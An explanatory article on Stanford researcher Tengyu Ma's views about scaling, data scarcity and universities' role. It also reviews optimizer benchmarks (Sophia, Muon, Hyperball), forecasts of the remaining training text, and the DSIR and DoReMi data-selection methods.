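# Tengyu Ma on scaling, data limits and the efficiency of pretraining

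## What has Tengyu Ma said about scaling, data and the role of universities?

Tengyu Ma is a computer scientist at Stanford University who studies the theory of machine learning and ways to make large language models cheaper to train. Two speaker biographies, AI Council's *Tengyu Ma* and AI Engineer's *Tengyu Ma*, describe his career. He earned his first degree at Tsinghua University and his doctorate at Princeton, where he worked with Sanjeev Arora on non-convex optimization, the mathematics of finding low points on a surface with many valleys. He has taught at Stanford since September 2018, according to the online directory The Org. In 2023 he took leave to start Voyage AI, which builds software that finds the documents a language model needs to answer a question. The database company MongoDB bought Voyage in February 2025, and Ma became its chief AI scientist but has kept his Stanford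 post.

Ma's public remarks on how AI should advance would fill two or three pages and make up a single argument. He thinks data and compute are both running short, so researchers must learn to get more out of each, and universities should do this work because they cannot compete on scale.

### Pretraining and scaling laws

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, the model learns to predict each next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one quarter gives 1.39, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Training software then computes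 the gradient, which shows how a small change to each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and a rule called the optimizer uses the gradient to update the parameters. The long-standing default is AdamW, a variant of the 2014 optimizer Adam.

Loss falls in a fairly regular way as models and their training data grow, and a formula that describes the fall is a scaling law. A DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann published the best-known one in 2022, along with a model named Chinchilla:

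L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, since no model can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink slowly as N and D grow. The fitted exponents α and β are both around 0.3, so doubling the data reduces the data term by less than a fifth.

For a fixed amount of compute (the arithmetic a training run performs), the formula implies that the best balance between model size and data is about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 1 billion parameters would therefore be trained on about 20 billion tokens, which is a Chinchilla ratio of 1x; training it on 160 billion tokens is 8x. Compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so a developer with a hundred times the compute would, at a ratio of 1x, train a 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens,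 ten times as much text.

### The 2024 interview

Ma gave his fullest statement in No Priors' *The evolution and promise of RAG architecture with Tengyu Ma* (2024), a 36-minute technology podcast episode dated 6 June. The host, Sarah Guo, was one of Voyage's lead investors, and most of the conversation is about Voyage's business. Pretraining and universities are discussed only for a few minutes near the start and in the last three minutes. The transcript in circulation, No Priors' *Insights from Tengu Ma on AI Retrieval*, is machine-made, as the misspelling of his name in its title suggests. It also has "IDEM" for Adam and "open eye" for OpenAI, so its wording may differ slightly from his.

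Ma said his group was focusing on efficient training and on reasoning. He said efficiency mattered "because we are running out of data and compute", and that the solution was to use both much better. He gave no figures and did not say when either would run out.

Developers can exhaust the stock of text written by people. They buy compute, though, and the largest companies have kept buying it so quickly that "running out" is hard to take literally in their case. The claim about compute makes more sense as a claim about price, and Ma's own examples in the interview are in dollars. For instance, he put the value of a 1.6-fold gain in training efficiency as the difference between $10 million and $16 million.

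Ma also emphasized cost in the long middle part, where he defended retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system converts a company's documents into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then converts each question into a vector, finds the documents with the closest vectors and gives only those to the language model. The main alternative was to use a long context window and give the model every document each time. Ma compared this to going through an entire library to answer a single question. He said many companies have 100 million tokens of documents, a hundred times what fits in a million-token window, and that a hundredfold difference in cost can separate an acceptable $100,000 from an unacceptable $10 million. He agreed that computing would get cheaper, but expected retrieval to get cheaper too.

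He reasoned the same way about Voyage's embedding models, the networks that produce the vectors. Customers want results within a second and sometimes within 50 milliseconds, which in his view rules out models of more than about 10 billion parameters. A model that small cannot excel at everything, so Voyage trained separate versions further on code or on legal text, and he reported improvements of 5% to 20% depending on the field. Those percentages deserve some caution because Ma was describing his own products to an investor in them. Voyage's approach of spending a fixed budget on better-chosen data is close to what he recommends for pretraining.

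He has added only a little since. *Supercharging Your RAG System* (Ma, 2024) and *RAG in 2025* (Ma, 2025) are both about retrieval. In the 2025 talk, his closest remark to the subject of pretraining was that embedding models of a given size have improved, which he attributed to work on everything from data selection and architecture to evaluation.

In a post on X accompanying a February 2025 paper, Ma discussed reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model tries problems and learns from whether it solved them. He wrote that it "works great" for the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1, but that its results improve only in proportion to the logarithm of compute. If ten times the compute adds five points to a test score, adding another five takes a hundred times the original amount. He thought the difficulty of the available training problems probably capped the gains as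 well. So by 2025 he saw the same two limits, costly compute and too little suitable data, in reasoning too.

The other post accompanies an October 2024 paper on the learning rate, the number that sets how large a step the optimizer takes. Developers commonly lower the learning rate along a curve planned for the whole run, so they have to choose the run's length before it starts. A warmup-stable-decay schedule raises the rate briefly, holds it constant for as long as the developer likes and then lowers it quickly at the end. Ma listed its advantages as lower loss, no compute budget to fix in advance and easier continued training. He was puzzled that the loss stays high through the constant phase and then falls abruptly during the final decay. He and his co-authors explained this by comparing training to moving down a river valley. Large steps carry the model quickly downstream but throw it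 from bank to bank, which keeps the measured loss high. Smaller steps then let it settle onto the river, and the loss falls to reflect the progress it has already made. The post adds a practical example of saving compute to the argument in the interview, but it doesn't discuss universities.

### What universities should work on

Near the end of the interview, Guo asked what academia was for in an age of scaling, given that most of Ma's former students now worked at OpenAI or Anthropic. Ma called the topic a little controversial and said academia should probably take up different questions from the ones industry is good at. If university researchers work only on scaling up, he said, "we don't have enough capital there." He compared universities' position to that of OpenAI, which argued that it could not remain a non-profit because a non-profit could never raise enough money to scale. He more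 or less agreed with that argument.

Universities can still do research that needs less money and more time. Ma told his students to ask "what will be the breakthrough in three to five years" and to leave the next version of GPT to OpenAI. He chose his lab's two main directions, optimizers and reasoning, on that basis. The field still relied on an optimizer that was ten years old, and he thought a gain of five to ten times might be possible within five years. Reasoning seemed to need new ideas, since he doubted that scaling alone would produce a model able to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

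His own lab's experience gives the time scale some support. By his account, he began working on optimizers around 2018 or 2019 and put several students on it, and the group went through a number of failed projects before publishing the optimizer Sophia in 2023. A company that ships a new model every few months would have had trouble justifying four or five years of that work. A large company can also employ a few researchers who work on nothing urgent, though Ma did not discuss this.

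Ma's argument is about dividing the work between universities and companies, and it doesn't show how universities could catch up. If an academic group made pretraining ten times cheaper and published the method, companies would adopt it too and keep their relative advantage. In Ma's own example, a tenfold gain would cut the cost of training GPT-5 from $100 million to $10 million, and OpenAI would save the money. His co-author Hong Liu emphasized access instead. In Stanford HAI's *A New Approach Trains Large Language Models in Half the Time*, an article about Sophia from the university's institute for human-centered AI, Liu said that language models "are not very accessible to smaller organizations or academic groups", and the article presents Sophia as an attempt to change that. A twofold saving does let a small group train a somewhat better model than before, but it does little to close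 the gap with the leading companies.

Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, estimated that companies had over a thousand times more compute than universities and built models 50 times larger. They wrote that no university in the world could build a frontier system on a par with industry's. Russell Wald, one of the co-authors, told CMSWire (*Universities Woefully Under-Resourced for AI Research Fight for Change*) that Stanford had about 300 of the graphics processors (GPUs) needed for AI training, while Microsoft was aiming for 1.8 million.

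The research group Epoch AI has more recent figures for companies, measured in units of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI at about 1.7 million units. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts Google DeepMind at between 1 million and 2.5 million at the end of 2025, and says OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. *How Universities Lead AI Research* (2026), from the consultancy BCG, identifies a National Science Foundation facility at the University of Texas at Austin as the largest computing commitment in the history of American universities. The facility will cost $457 million over ten years, which BCG compares with a few weeks of spending by one of the big cloud companies. That sum equals a little over three days of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026.

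These numbers support the first step of Ma's argument, that universities lack the capital to scale, but they don't settle what should be done about it. Klyman and colleagues concluded that governments should continue to invest in public-sector AI. In the interview, Ma drew a conclusion only about which problems researchers should choose.

### Do small experiments carry over?

The obvious weakness in Ma's plan is that a university can test a new training method only on fairly small models, while the savings he has in mind come from large ones. A method that helps small models may not help large ones. For example, an optimizer might be twice as fast as AdamW at 100 million parameters but only 1.5 times as fast at 1 billion. If the decline continued at that rate, the advantage would be gone at 10 billion. Testing at a single size can't reveal the decline, and even a series of small tests only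 lets researchers extrapolate to larger models.

Past attempts to improve on Adam give reason for doubt. A tutorial at the machine-learning conference ICML (2026) describes them as a mess, saying that most failed and that each new method in a huge literature "works in my paper". A 2020 benchmark that the tutorial cites found that newer methods consistently failed to outperform Adam. The tutorial also mentions a major language model whose release was delayed because its developers had tried a new method, which helps explain why companies are slow to adopt academic proposals.

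AdamW itself, however, came from a university. Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter developed it at the University of Freiburg. According to the same tutorial, reviewers rejected their paper three times, and the matter was finally settled because many other groups had tried the method and found that it worked. So an optimizer from a university can become the industry's default if people with bigger machines are willing to test it.

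Ma did not address the objection directly in the interview, but he relayed a secondhand report that bears on it. Someone at Facebook (the transcript is unclear about who) had used Sophia to train a large model on several kinds of data and found a 1.6-fold gain in efficiency. Ma did not know the model's size but assumed it had more than 100 billion parameters. If the report is right, Sophia kept much of its benefit at a far larger scale. But the gain was smaller than the twofold speedup the Stanford group had measured on models about the size of GPT-2, whereas Liu had told Stanford HAI that Sophia's advantage should only increase as models grow. One unpublished result, from a different kind of model and without a known baseline, is not enough to show whether the advantage grows or shrinks with scale.

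Universities can now do part of this checking themselves. Stanford's *From the lab* lists PSI-32B among the projects on the university's shared Marlowe cluster. The model learns to predict how the physical world changes in response to actions, and has 32 billion parameters, far more than GPT-2. But it is a single model, and measuring how a speedup changes with scale requires training many models, at several sizes, with both the new method and the old one. When Ma announced Sophia on X in 2023, he wrote that it could cut the cost of a training run from $2 million to $1 million, adding "if scaling laws hold" in brackets.

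## Does a better optimizer make pretraining much cheaper?

Ma presented Sophia in May 2023 as a way to halve a $2 million training bill, and in the 2024 No Priors interview he said he hoped better optimizers would bring a gain of five to ten times. He has since co-authored a large retest of Sophia and other optimizers, which found much smaller gains.

### How Sophia works

AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If a parameter's gradient is steady, the result is close to 1 or −1 whether the gradient is large or small. AdamW therefore moves all such parameters by about the same distance, which the learning rate sets.

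Sophia divides the averaged gradient by an estimate of curvature instead. Curvature is how quickly the gradient changes as the parameter moves, so it is high in a narrow valley and low on a gentle slope. The full table of curvatures, the Hessian, has an entry for every pair of parameters, which is far too many to compute for a language model. Sophia estimates only the diagonal, one number per parameter, and refreshes it about every ten steps to save time. Leaving out weight decay (a slight shrinking of the parameters at each step), the update is:

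θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η · clip(m_t / max(γh_t, ε), 1)

Here θ is the parameter, η the learning rate, m the averaged gradient and h the averaged curvature estimate. The constant γ scales the curvature, and ε is a tiny positive number that keeps the divisor above zero. The clip function replaces any value above 1 with 1 and any value below −1 with −1, so no parameter can move further than η in one step.

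Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvatures of 10 and 0.1 and distances from the minimum of 0.1 and 1. Each gradient is curvature times distance, so the gradients are 1 and 0.1. With equal-sized steps of 0.1, the first parameter reaches its minimum in one step but the second needs ten. Steps of 1 would get the second parameter to its minimum in one step, but they would move the first one 0.9 past its minimum and raise the loss from 0.1 to about 4. Dividing each gradient by its curvature gives 0.1 and 1, which are the distances to the minimum, so with η and γ both set to 1, both parameters reach their minimum in one step.

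Clipping protects against bad estimates. If the second curvature estimate were an outdated 0.001, the division would give a step of 100 and the parameter would overshoot. Clipping limits the step to 1. Unlike in this example, curvature on a real loss surface changes as the parameters move, and parameters affect one another in ways that the diagonal leaves out, so only experiments can show how much Sophia helps.

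Hong Liu, Ma and three colleagues ran the first experiments on GPT-2 models with 125 million to 770 million parameters. In *Sophia* (2023) they reported that their optimizer needed half as many steps as Adam, and they later extended the result to 1.5 billion parameters.

### The 2025 retest

Other researchers soon had trouble using Sophia as a simple replacement for AdamW. Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, tried it on BERT and T5, two older language models. Some early BERT runs broke down numerically, and the group switched to a different number format for the comparison. On T5, Sophia either diverged at higher learning rates or performed poorly until they added an adjustment. They found that a properly tuned AdamW remained competitive.

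Ma and three Stanford colleagues, including Wen and Hall, published a broader test in September 2025. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* compared 11 optimizers, including AdamW, on models of 0.1 billion to 1.2 billion parameters at Chinchilla ratios of 1x to 8x. The researchers suspected that many published speedups came from poor hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer chooses before training. Several earlier papers had taken AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3. Tuning only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. A new optimizer could therefore appear to give a 2x speedup without being any better than AdamW.

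To avoid this, the group tuned every optimizer in three phases:

- In the first phase they changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and went round again until nothing helped. They did this in six combinations of model size and data.
- They then retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values shifted with scale, in six further combinations.
- For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, where full tuning cost too much, they fitted formulas to the earlier results and extrapolated the best settings. As a check they ran a full search for AdamW at 1x, and the extrapolated settings came within 0.003 of the best loss.

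They measured speedup in tokens. If AdamW would need 13 billion tokens to match the loss another optimizer reached with 10 billion, the speedup is 1.3x. No speedup exceeded about 1.4x, and the gains shrank as the models grew.

| Optimizer | Speedup in earlier papers | Retest, up to about 0.5B parameters | Retest, 1.2B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2x | No significant speedup | Not tested |
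| MARS | 2x | Under 1.2x on average | Not tested |
| Soap | 1.4x | About 1.3x | About 1.1x |
| Muon | 2x | About 1.3x | About 1.1x |

The best-performing optimizers treat each layer's parameters as a matrix instead of adjusting every number separately. In the averaged gradient for a matrix, a few directions may be much stronger than the rest. Muon, for example, uses five rounds of matrix multiplication to make all the directions about equally strong. Soap runs a version of Adam in a rotated coordinate system fitted to each matrix.

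At 1.2 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues measured the remaining 1.1x speedup in tokens, but a matrix-based optimizer can add up to about 10% to the computation in each step, which would cancel most of the saving. The lower loss also didn't improve the models' scores on ten standard benchmarks, where AdamW averaged 67.15 and Muon 66.98. NAdamW, a 2016 variant of Adam with a different form of momentum, did about as well as Muon and Soap.

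The group's fitted scaling laws predict that Muon will fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters and a ratio of 1x. I would not put much weight on that, since the predicted gap is only about 0.002, smaller than the typical error of either fit. At a fixed model size, however, the matrix-based optimizers gained more as the amount of data rose, which matters because developers often train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

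### Why Sophia's speedup disappeared

The original Sophia comparison was fairer than most because Liu and colleagues tuned AdamW's peak learning rate. But their code did not fully shuffle the training text, and Wen and colleagues found that this made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it is with properly shuffled data. They did not explain why. Probably neighbouring batches (the groups of text a model processes before each update) contained related material, so successive gradients pointed in similar directions and large steps overshot. Liu and colleagues had found the best learning rate for their own code, but AdamW would have trained faster with properly shuffled data and a higher rate.

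In the retest, Sophia trailed AdamW in the smallest runs and moved slightly ahead as either the model or the data grew. This fits Liu's expectation of a growing advantage and doesn't rule out the 1.6x gain reported from Facebook. However, the group tested Sophia only in the first phase of tuning, so it has no Sophia results above about half a billion parameters. The 1.6x figure is also weak evidence, because its baseline is unknown and a poorly tuned AdamW can by itself produce an apparent 2x gain.

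An independent group at the Swiss university EPFL got worse results with Sophia. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 2,900 models to compare AdamW with other recent methods. On a 124-million-parameter model with batches of about 16,000 tokens, Sophia diverged once training ran past the Chinchilla-optimal length, even at lower learning rates. With batches eight times as large, it lasted longer but diverged shortly after 130,000 steps. In short runs with the larger batches, it was one of only two methods that failed to beat AdamW.

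The two groups disagree about which optimizer is best. At 720 million parameters, Semenov and colleagues at EPFL ranked AdEMAMix and MARS above Muon. AdEMAMix adds a second, slower average of past gradients to AdamW, and MARS is designed to reduce the noise in each gradient. Wen and colleagues at Stanford attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. The EPFL group did its heaviest tuning with batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, while the Stanford group used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, which favours methods that average the noise away. For the larger EPFL runs, which used batches of a million tokens, the Stanford group blamed learning rates carried over from smaller models. A developer choosing an optimizer would have to repeat the comparison on its own hardware and at its own batch size.

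### Do large developers use Muon?

In September 2025 Wen and colleagues wrote that developers had not widely adopted the new optimizers, citing Llama 3 and Qwen3 among others. The notable exception they named was Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot trained with MuonClip, a variant of Muon.

A company paying for a run of that size presumably had good reason to think Muon would help. The run shows that a matrix-based optimizer can train a very large model successfully, which nobody has shown publicly for Sophia. But it does not show how much money Muon saved, since that would take a second run of the same model with a well-tuned AdamW. Moonshot's earlier study had reported a 2x speedup for Muon, but only at a Chinchilla ratio of 1x. The leading American companies publish little about how they pretrain their models, so they may be using similar methods.

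### Hyperball

In June 2026 Ma and four co-authors proposed a way to stop Muon's advantage from shrinking. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), they reconsidered what weight decay does. Modern language models rescale their internal signals to a standard size, so doubling every number in a weight matrix often changes the output very little. The matrix's direction, meaning the proportions among its numbers, matters more.

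The overall size of the matrix still affects training, because a step of a given length turns a large matrix through a smaller angle than a small one. Ordinary updates tend to make the matrix grow and weight decay shrinks it, so the angle it turns at each step depends on where the two balance. Hyperball sets the angle more directly:

W_{t+1} = R · N(W_t − ηR · N(u_t))

W is the weight matrix and u is the update that a base optimizer such as Muon computes. N divides a matrix by its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and R is W's initial norm. Suppose R is 50 and η is 0.01. Hyperball scales the update to a norm of 0.5, whatever its original size, and then scales the updated matrix back to a norm of 50. If the update is at right angles to W, the matrix turns by about 0.57 degrees.

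On models with 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball achieved a speedup of 20% to 30%, meaning that AdamW would have needed 1.2 to 1.3 times as many tokens to match it. Muon with ordinary weight decay had a speedup of about 1.1x. The paper's introduction describes the 20% to 30% as a gain over Muon with weight decay, but the experiments measure it against AdamW, so Hyperball itself contributes roughly 1.1x to 1.2x. The gain grew with longer training.

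Hyperball also made the best learning rate more stable. The best rate shifted by a factor of about 1.4 across large changes in a model's width or depth, compared with 2 to 4 for the usual methods. This could be valuable to university groups and others who must choose settings on small models and hope they carry over to larger ones.

The rest of the evidence is mixed. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 159 billion tokens finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's, but Wen and colleagues chose the hyperparameters for both runs by hand, and the 2025 retest had shown that such comparisons can be misleading. On a public benchmark that counts training steps, Hyperball cut Adam's total from 5,625 to 4,875. Tuned Muon took 3,325 steps with or without Hyperball, and the final losses were almost identical.

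In a July critique, *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) noted that Muon with Hyperball learns more slowly than ordinary Muon at first and overtakes it later. They recorded how fast Hyperball turned each matrix, then adjusted ordinary Muon's learning rate at every step so that its matrices turned at the same speed. Muon's loss curve then largely resembled Hyperball's, and the reverse experiment also worked. They concluded that Hyperball mostly acts as a hidden learning-rate schedule and does not find better directions to move in.

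They also found no direct evidence that Hyperball beats ordinary Muon throughout training, though the final loss matters more for a developer's budget. They did not test AdamW, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

In September, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), several of them at the Chinese AI developer StepFun, tested the idea more precisely in *HyperTransfer*. In one comparison, tuned Muon finished at a loss of 3.238 and Hyperball at 3.221. When they gave Muon a learning rate calculated to reproduce Hyperball's effective schedule, it also reached 3.221. Hyperball's advantage depended heavily on the final learning rate. When both optimizers' rates fell to zero, Muon reached 3.217 and Hyperball 3.213.

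So the critics have a good case that the gain comes from the schedule, though a schedule that saves tokens still saves money. A developer who has already found a very good schedule for Muon may get little more from Hyperball.

### How far is five to ten times?

Small improvements can compound into a large one if each still works when combined with the others. Six gains of 1.3x make 4.8x and nine make 10.6x, so Ma's range of 5x to 10x would take about six to nine. If each gain were only 1.1x, it would take about 17 to reach 5x and about 24 to reach 10x.

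Ma made his forecast in June 2024, so its five years end in mid-2029. Two years in, the best result in his group's tuned comparisons at 1.2 billion parameters was a gain of 1.2x to 1.3x over AdamW, from combining Muon and Hyperball. Getting from there to 5x would take about five more gains of 1.3x, and all of them would have to last as models grow. A single breakthrough, the kind of result he wants universities to pursue, could get there faster, but none of the optimizers in these tests comes close to 5x.

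Even the smaller gains are still worthwhile. Ignoring any extra computation per step, a 1.3x speedup would cut Ma's $2 million bill to about $1.54 million, and a 1.1x speedup would cut it to about $1.82 million. On a $100 million run, a 1.3x speedup would save about $23 million. Ma's forecast covered only optimizers, so any savings from better-chosen training data would be additional.

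## Is training data running out, and how far does choosing it better help?

Ma told No Priors in June 2024 that data were running out, which was a common view. That April, Stanford's annual AI Index warned that companies could use up the available text within months, according to Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* The Index had taken its projection from Epoch AI, which had already revised it and expected public text to last another five or six years.

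### How much text is there?

Epoch published the new forecast on 6 June 2024, the date of Ma's podcast episode. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) multiplied the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index by an average of about 7,000 bytes of text per page and by a quarter of a token per byte. Allowing for uncertainty in each figure, they put the indexed web at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

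Much of this text is useless for training. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use 10% to 40% of web text after removing duplicates. They then raised their estimate because a model still learns something from training on the same text again. If a fifth of the indexed web is usable and repetition triples the effective amount, the result is 306 trillion tokens, close to their central estimate of 300 trillion.

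The largest training sets in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach about 330 trillion in four more years, so the central forecast was that the stock of training data would be fully used in 2028, with an 80% range of 2026 to 2032. Companies often train small models on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio suggests, because small models are cheaper to run. If they trained at five times the ratio, the forecast moved up to 2027.

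In its first forecast, in 2022, Epoch predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It later pushed the date back because other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than books and scientific papers, and that models could read the same text several times with little harm. These findings meant developers could use more of the internet, even though it had not grown much.

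Researchers still cite the Epoch forecast, for example in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026). In *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, a lecture at Berkeley in February 2026, Eric Tramel of Nvidia gave a newer and rougher estimate of how much text a developer can actually obtain.

| Text counted | Trillion tokens | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
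| Whole web, including pages outside search indexes | 3,100 | Villalobos and colleagues |
| Indexed web | 510 | Villalobos and colleagues |
| Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | 130 | Villalobos and colleagues |
| Usable public text, with an allowance for repetition | 300 | Villalobos and colleagues |
| Common Crawl after filtering | 15 | Tramel |
| Licensed forums and social media | 1 to 2 | Tramel |
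| Licensed news, books and academic text | 0.1 to 1 | Tramel |

The estimates of 300 trillion and 15 trillion tokens differ mostly because they count different things. Tramel counts each token once and looks only at Common Crawl, which holds about a quarter of the indexed web. Multiplying his figure by four for the rest of the web and by three for repetition gives 180 trillion, which is within Epoch's range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. But the smaller number may be more realistic for a developer without a search engine's crawler.

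Some of the published models in Tramel's charts were trained on 30 to 40 trillion tokens, about twice his total for filtered and licensed text. Their developers must have repeated text, generated some or found more elsewhere. Companies are also buying books. In July 2026 TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies snap up used books in bulk") described single orders of 1,000 to a million copies. At around 100,000 tokens a book, a million different titles would add only 0.1 trillion tokens, so the buyers presumably want quality more than volume.

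So Ma was early in 2024 if he meant that companies had already used up the public web, but his premise holds up well as a description of the trend. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year web text grows by 3% while pretraining compute grows fourfold. At a constant Chinchilla ratio, four times the compute requires twice the text.

### Sutskever and Vinyals on the limits of pretraining

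OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever made the best-known statement of the problem on 13 December 2024, at the NeurIPS conference in Vancouver. He was accepting an award for a 2014 paper he wrote with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever predicts major shift in AI development* (2024). He said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", according to a transcript, CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*. He argued that compute keeps growing but data do not, "because we have but one internet."

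In November 2025, Vinyals, by then a co-lead of Google's Gemini models, rejected the belief that scaling was over. In a post on X that Tramel quotes, he wrote that his team had never seen a bigger improvement than the one from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3.0, and that there were "no walls in sight".

Sutskever and Vinyals can both be right, because Sutskever was talking about the supply of text and Vinyals about how much one model had improved. A developer can improve a model by filtering better, changing its architecture or spending more compute on the same text, and Vinyals's remark doesn't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of new data. Vinyals's colleague Sebastian Borgeaud, a pretraining lead for Gemini 3, gave an interview a month later. The show notes, in Brapodd's *DeepMind Gemini 3 Lead* (2025), describe a shift from an era of "infinite data" to a data-limited one in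 which curation matters as much as volume, which is close to Ma's position.

### Repeating and rewriting text

The simplest way to stretch a fixed supply of text is to train on it more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text, but that the gains fell quickly after that. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) still uses that result as its starting point. With four passes, Tramel's 15 trillion tokens would be equivalent to almost 60 trillion.

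Tramel puts the limit at about two passes for mixture-of-experts models, citing practitioners' experience. Each part of such a network is trained on only a fraction of the text, so it memorizes its share sooner. But *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) reports that Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, was trained on four passes over 570 billion tokens of filtered web text. Its developers had earlier found that repeating good text could be better than training once on a larger, worse collection.

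Developers can also have a language model rewrite each page. In Tramel's example, a sentence about California generating 285 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2019 is reworded but keeps the place, year and amount. He cites a study of more than 1,000 models in which training on one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary web text sped up training five to ten times. Rewritten text alone was no better than ordinary web text. Kimi K2's developers found that training on ten different rewrites once each was at least as good as training on one rewrite ten times.

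Rewriting is therefore a more effective form of repetition, and it takes relatively little compute. Tramel, whose employer sells the chips that do this work, calculates that generating 1.9 trillion tokens takes about 15% of the compute needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 6.3 trillion. But a faithful rewrite adds no facts to the original, so this method still depends on what is already on the internet.

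### How DSIR chooses texts

Ma co-authored two methods for choosing training data in 2023, both with his Stanford colleague Percy Liang and the student Sang Michael Xie. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, introduced DSIR, which picks texts from a large raw collection so that the selection resembles a smaller target collection, such as Wikipedia and books. It gives each text a weight:

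w_i = p̂(z_i) / q̂(z_i)

Here z_i is a summary of text i, p̂ is the estimated probability of that summary in the target collection, and q̂ is its estimated probability in the raw collection. DSIR makes the summary by counting the words and pairs of neighbouring words in the text and sorting them into 10,000 buckets. The probability of a text is the product of its buckets' probabilities.

Suppose there are only two words, "cell" and "click", and DSIR counts single words but not pairs. In the target collection "cell" makes up 80% of the words and "click" 20%, while in the raw collection the shares are 40% and 60%. The text "cell cell click" has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 in the target and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096 in the raw collection, so its weight is 1.33. For "click click cell" the probabilities are 0.032 and 0.144, so the weight is 0.22. DSIR then draws texts at random in proportion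 to their weights, without drawing any text twice, so "cell cell click" is six times as likely as "click click cell" to be drawn first. Drawing at random keeps some variety that would be lost by taking only the texts with the highest weights.

The method is fast because it only counts words. One machine with 96 processor cores took 4.5 hours to select 100 million documents from The Pile, a public collection of 800 gigabytes.

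Xie and colleagues tested DSIR on two small models:

- They continued the pretraining of RoBERTa-base on text chosen for each of eight tasks, such as classifying news or biomedical papers. The average F1 score (an accuracy measure out of 100) was 83.76 with DSIR, 82.58 with randomly chosen text and 83.46 with text that experts had picked.
- They trained a BERT-base model from scratch with Wikipedia and books as the target. It averaged 82.30 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, against 80.25 for random selection and 79.85 for the kind of filter used for GPT-3.

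Matching the experts automatically is useful, but the 0.3-point lead over them is small compared with the variation between runs, which exceeded 4 points on one of the eight tasks. A stricter version of the GPT-3 filter, which kept only the highest-scoring texts, came within about 0.1 points of DSIR in the first experiment and 0.8 in the second. Both models have little more than 100 million parameters, and neither generates text as a modern chatbot does. The choice of target also matters, since using the worst target for each task lowered the F1 score by 6% on average.

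### How DoReMi sets the proportions of sources

*DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) works on whole sources instead of single texts. The Pile has 22 sources, including web pages, computer code and court opinions, and its creators set each source's share by judgement. *DoReMi* replaced that judgement with two small training runs.

First they trained a reference model with 280 million parameters on the standard proportions. Then they trained a second model of the same size, the proxy, and compared its loss on each source with the reference model's. The difference is the excess loss. A high value means that the proxy still has something to learn that a model of its size can learn. Text that is simply unpredictable gives both models a high loss and so a small difference. The proxy's training solves

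min_θ max_α Σ_i α_i · (proxy loss on source i − reference loss on source i)

where θ stands for the proxy's parameters and α_i for the share of source i. The shares move towards the sources where the proxy is furthest behind, while the proxy tries to catch up. At each step DoReMi multiplies every share by e raised to the power of that source's excess loss, treating negative values as zero, and rescales the shares to add up to 1. With two sources at 50% each and excess losses of 0.3 and 0.1, the new shares would be about 55% and 45%.

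Finally, they averaged the shares over the whole run and used the averages to train a model with 8 billion parameters. After 75,000 steps it was as accurate as a model trained for 200,000 steps on The Pile's standard proportions, which they report as a 2.6x speedup. After 200,000 steps it was 6.5 percentage points ahead on average across five tests, mostly of question answering. The two small runs used 8% of the large run's compute, so the net speedup was about 2.2x.

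This is a much bigger gain than any optimizer achieved in the retest by Wen and colleagues, but the baseline was weaker because nobody had tuned The Pile's proportions. DoReMi raised the share of The Pile's main web-crawl source from 11% to 61% and cut arXiv papers from 10.5% to 0.4%. Someone adjusting the shares by trial and error might have found part of the gain. On the dataset for Google's GLaM model, which has only eight sources, the first round of DoReMi did about as well as equal shares. A second round did as well as proportions that GLaM's developers had tuned using the test tasks.

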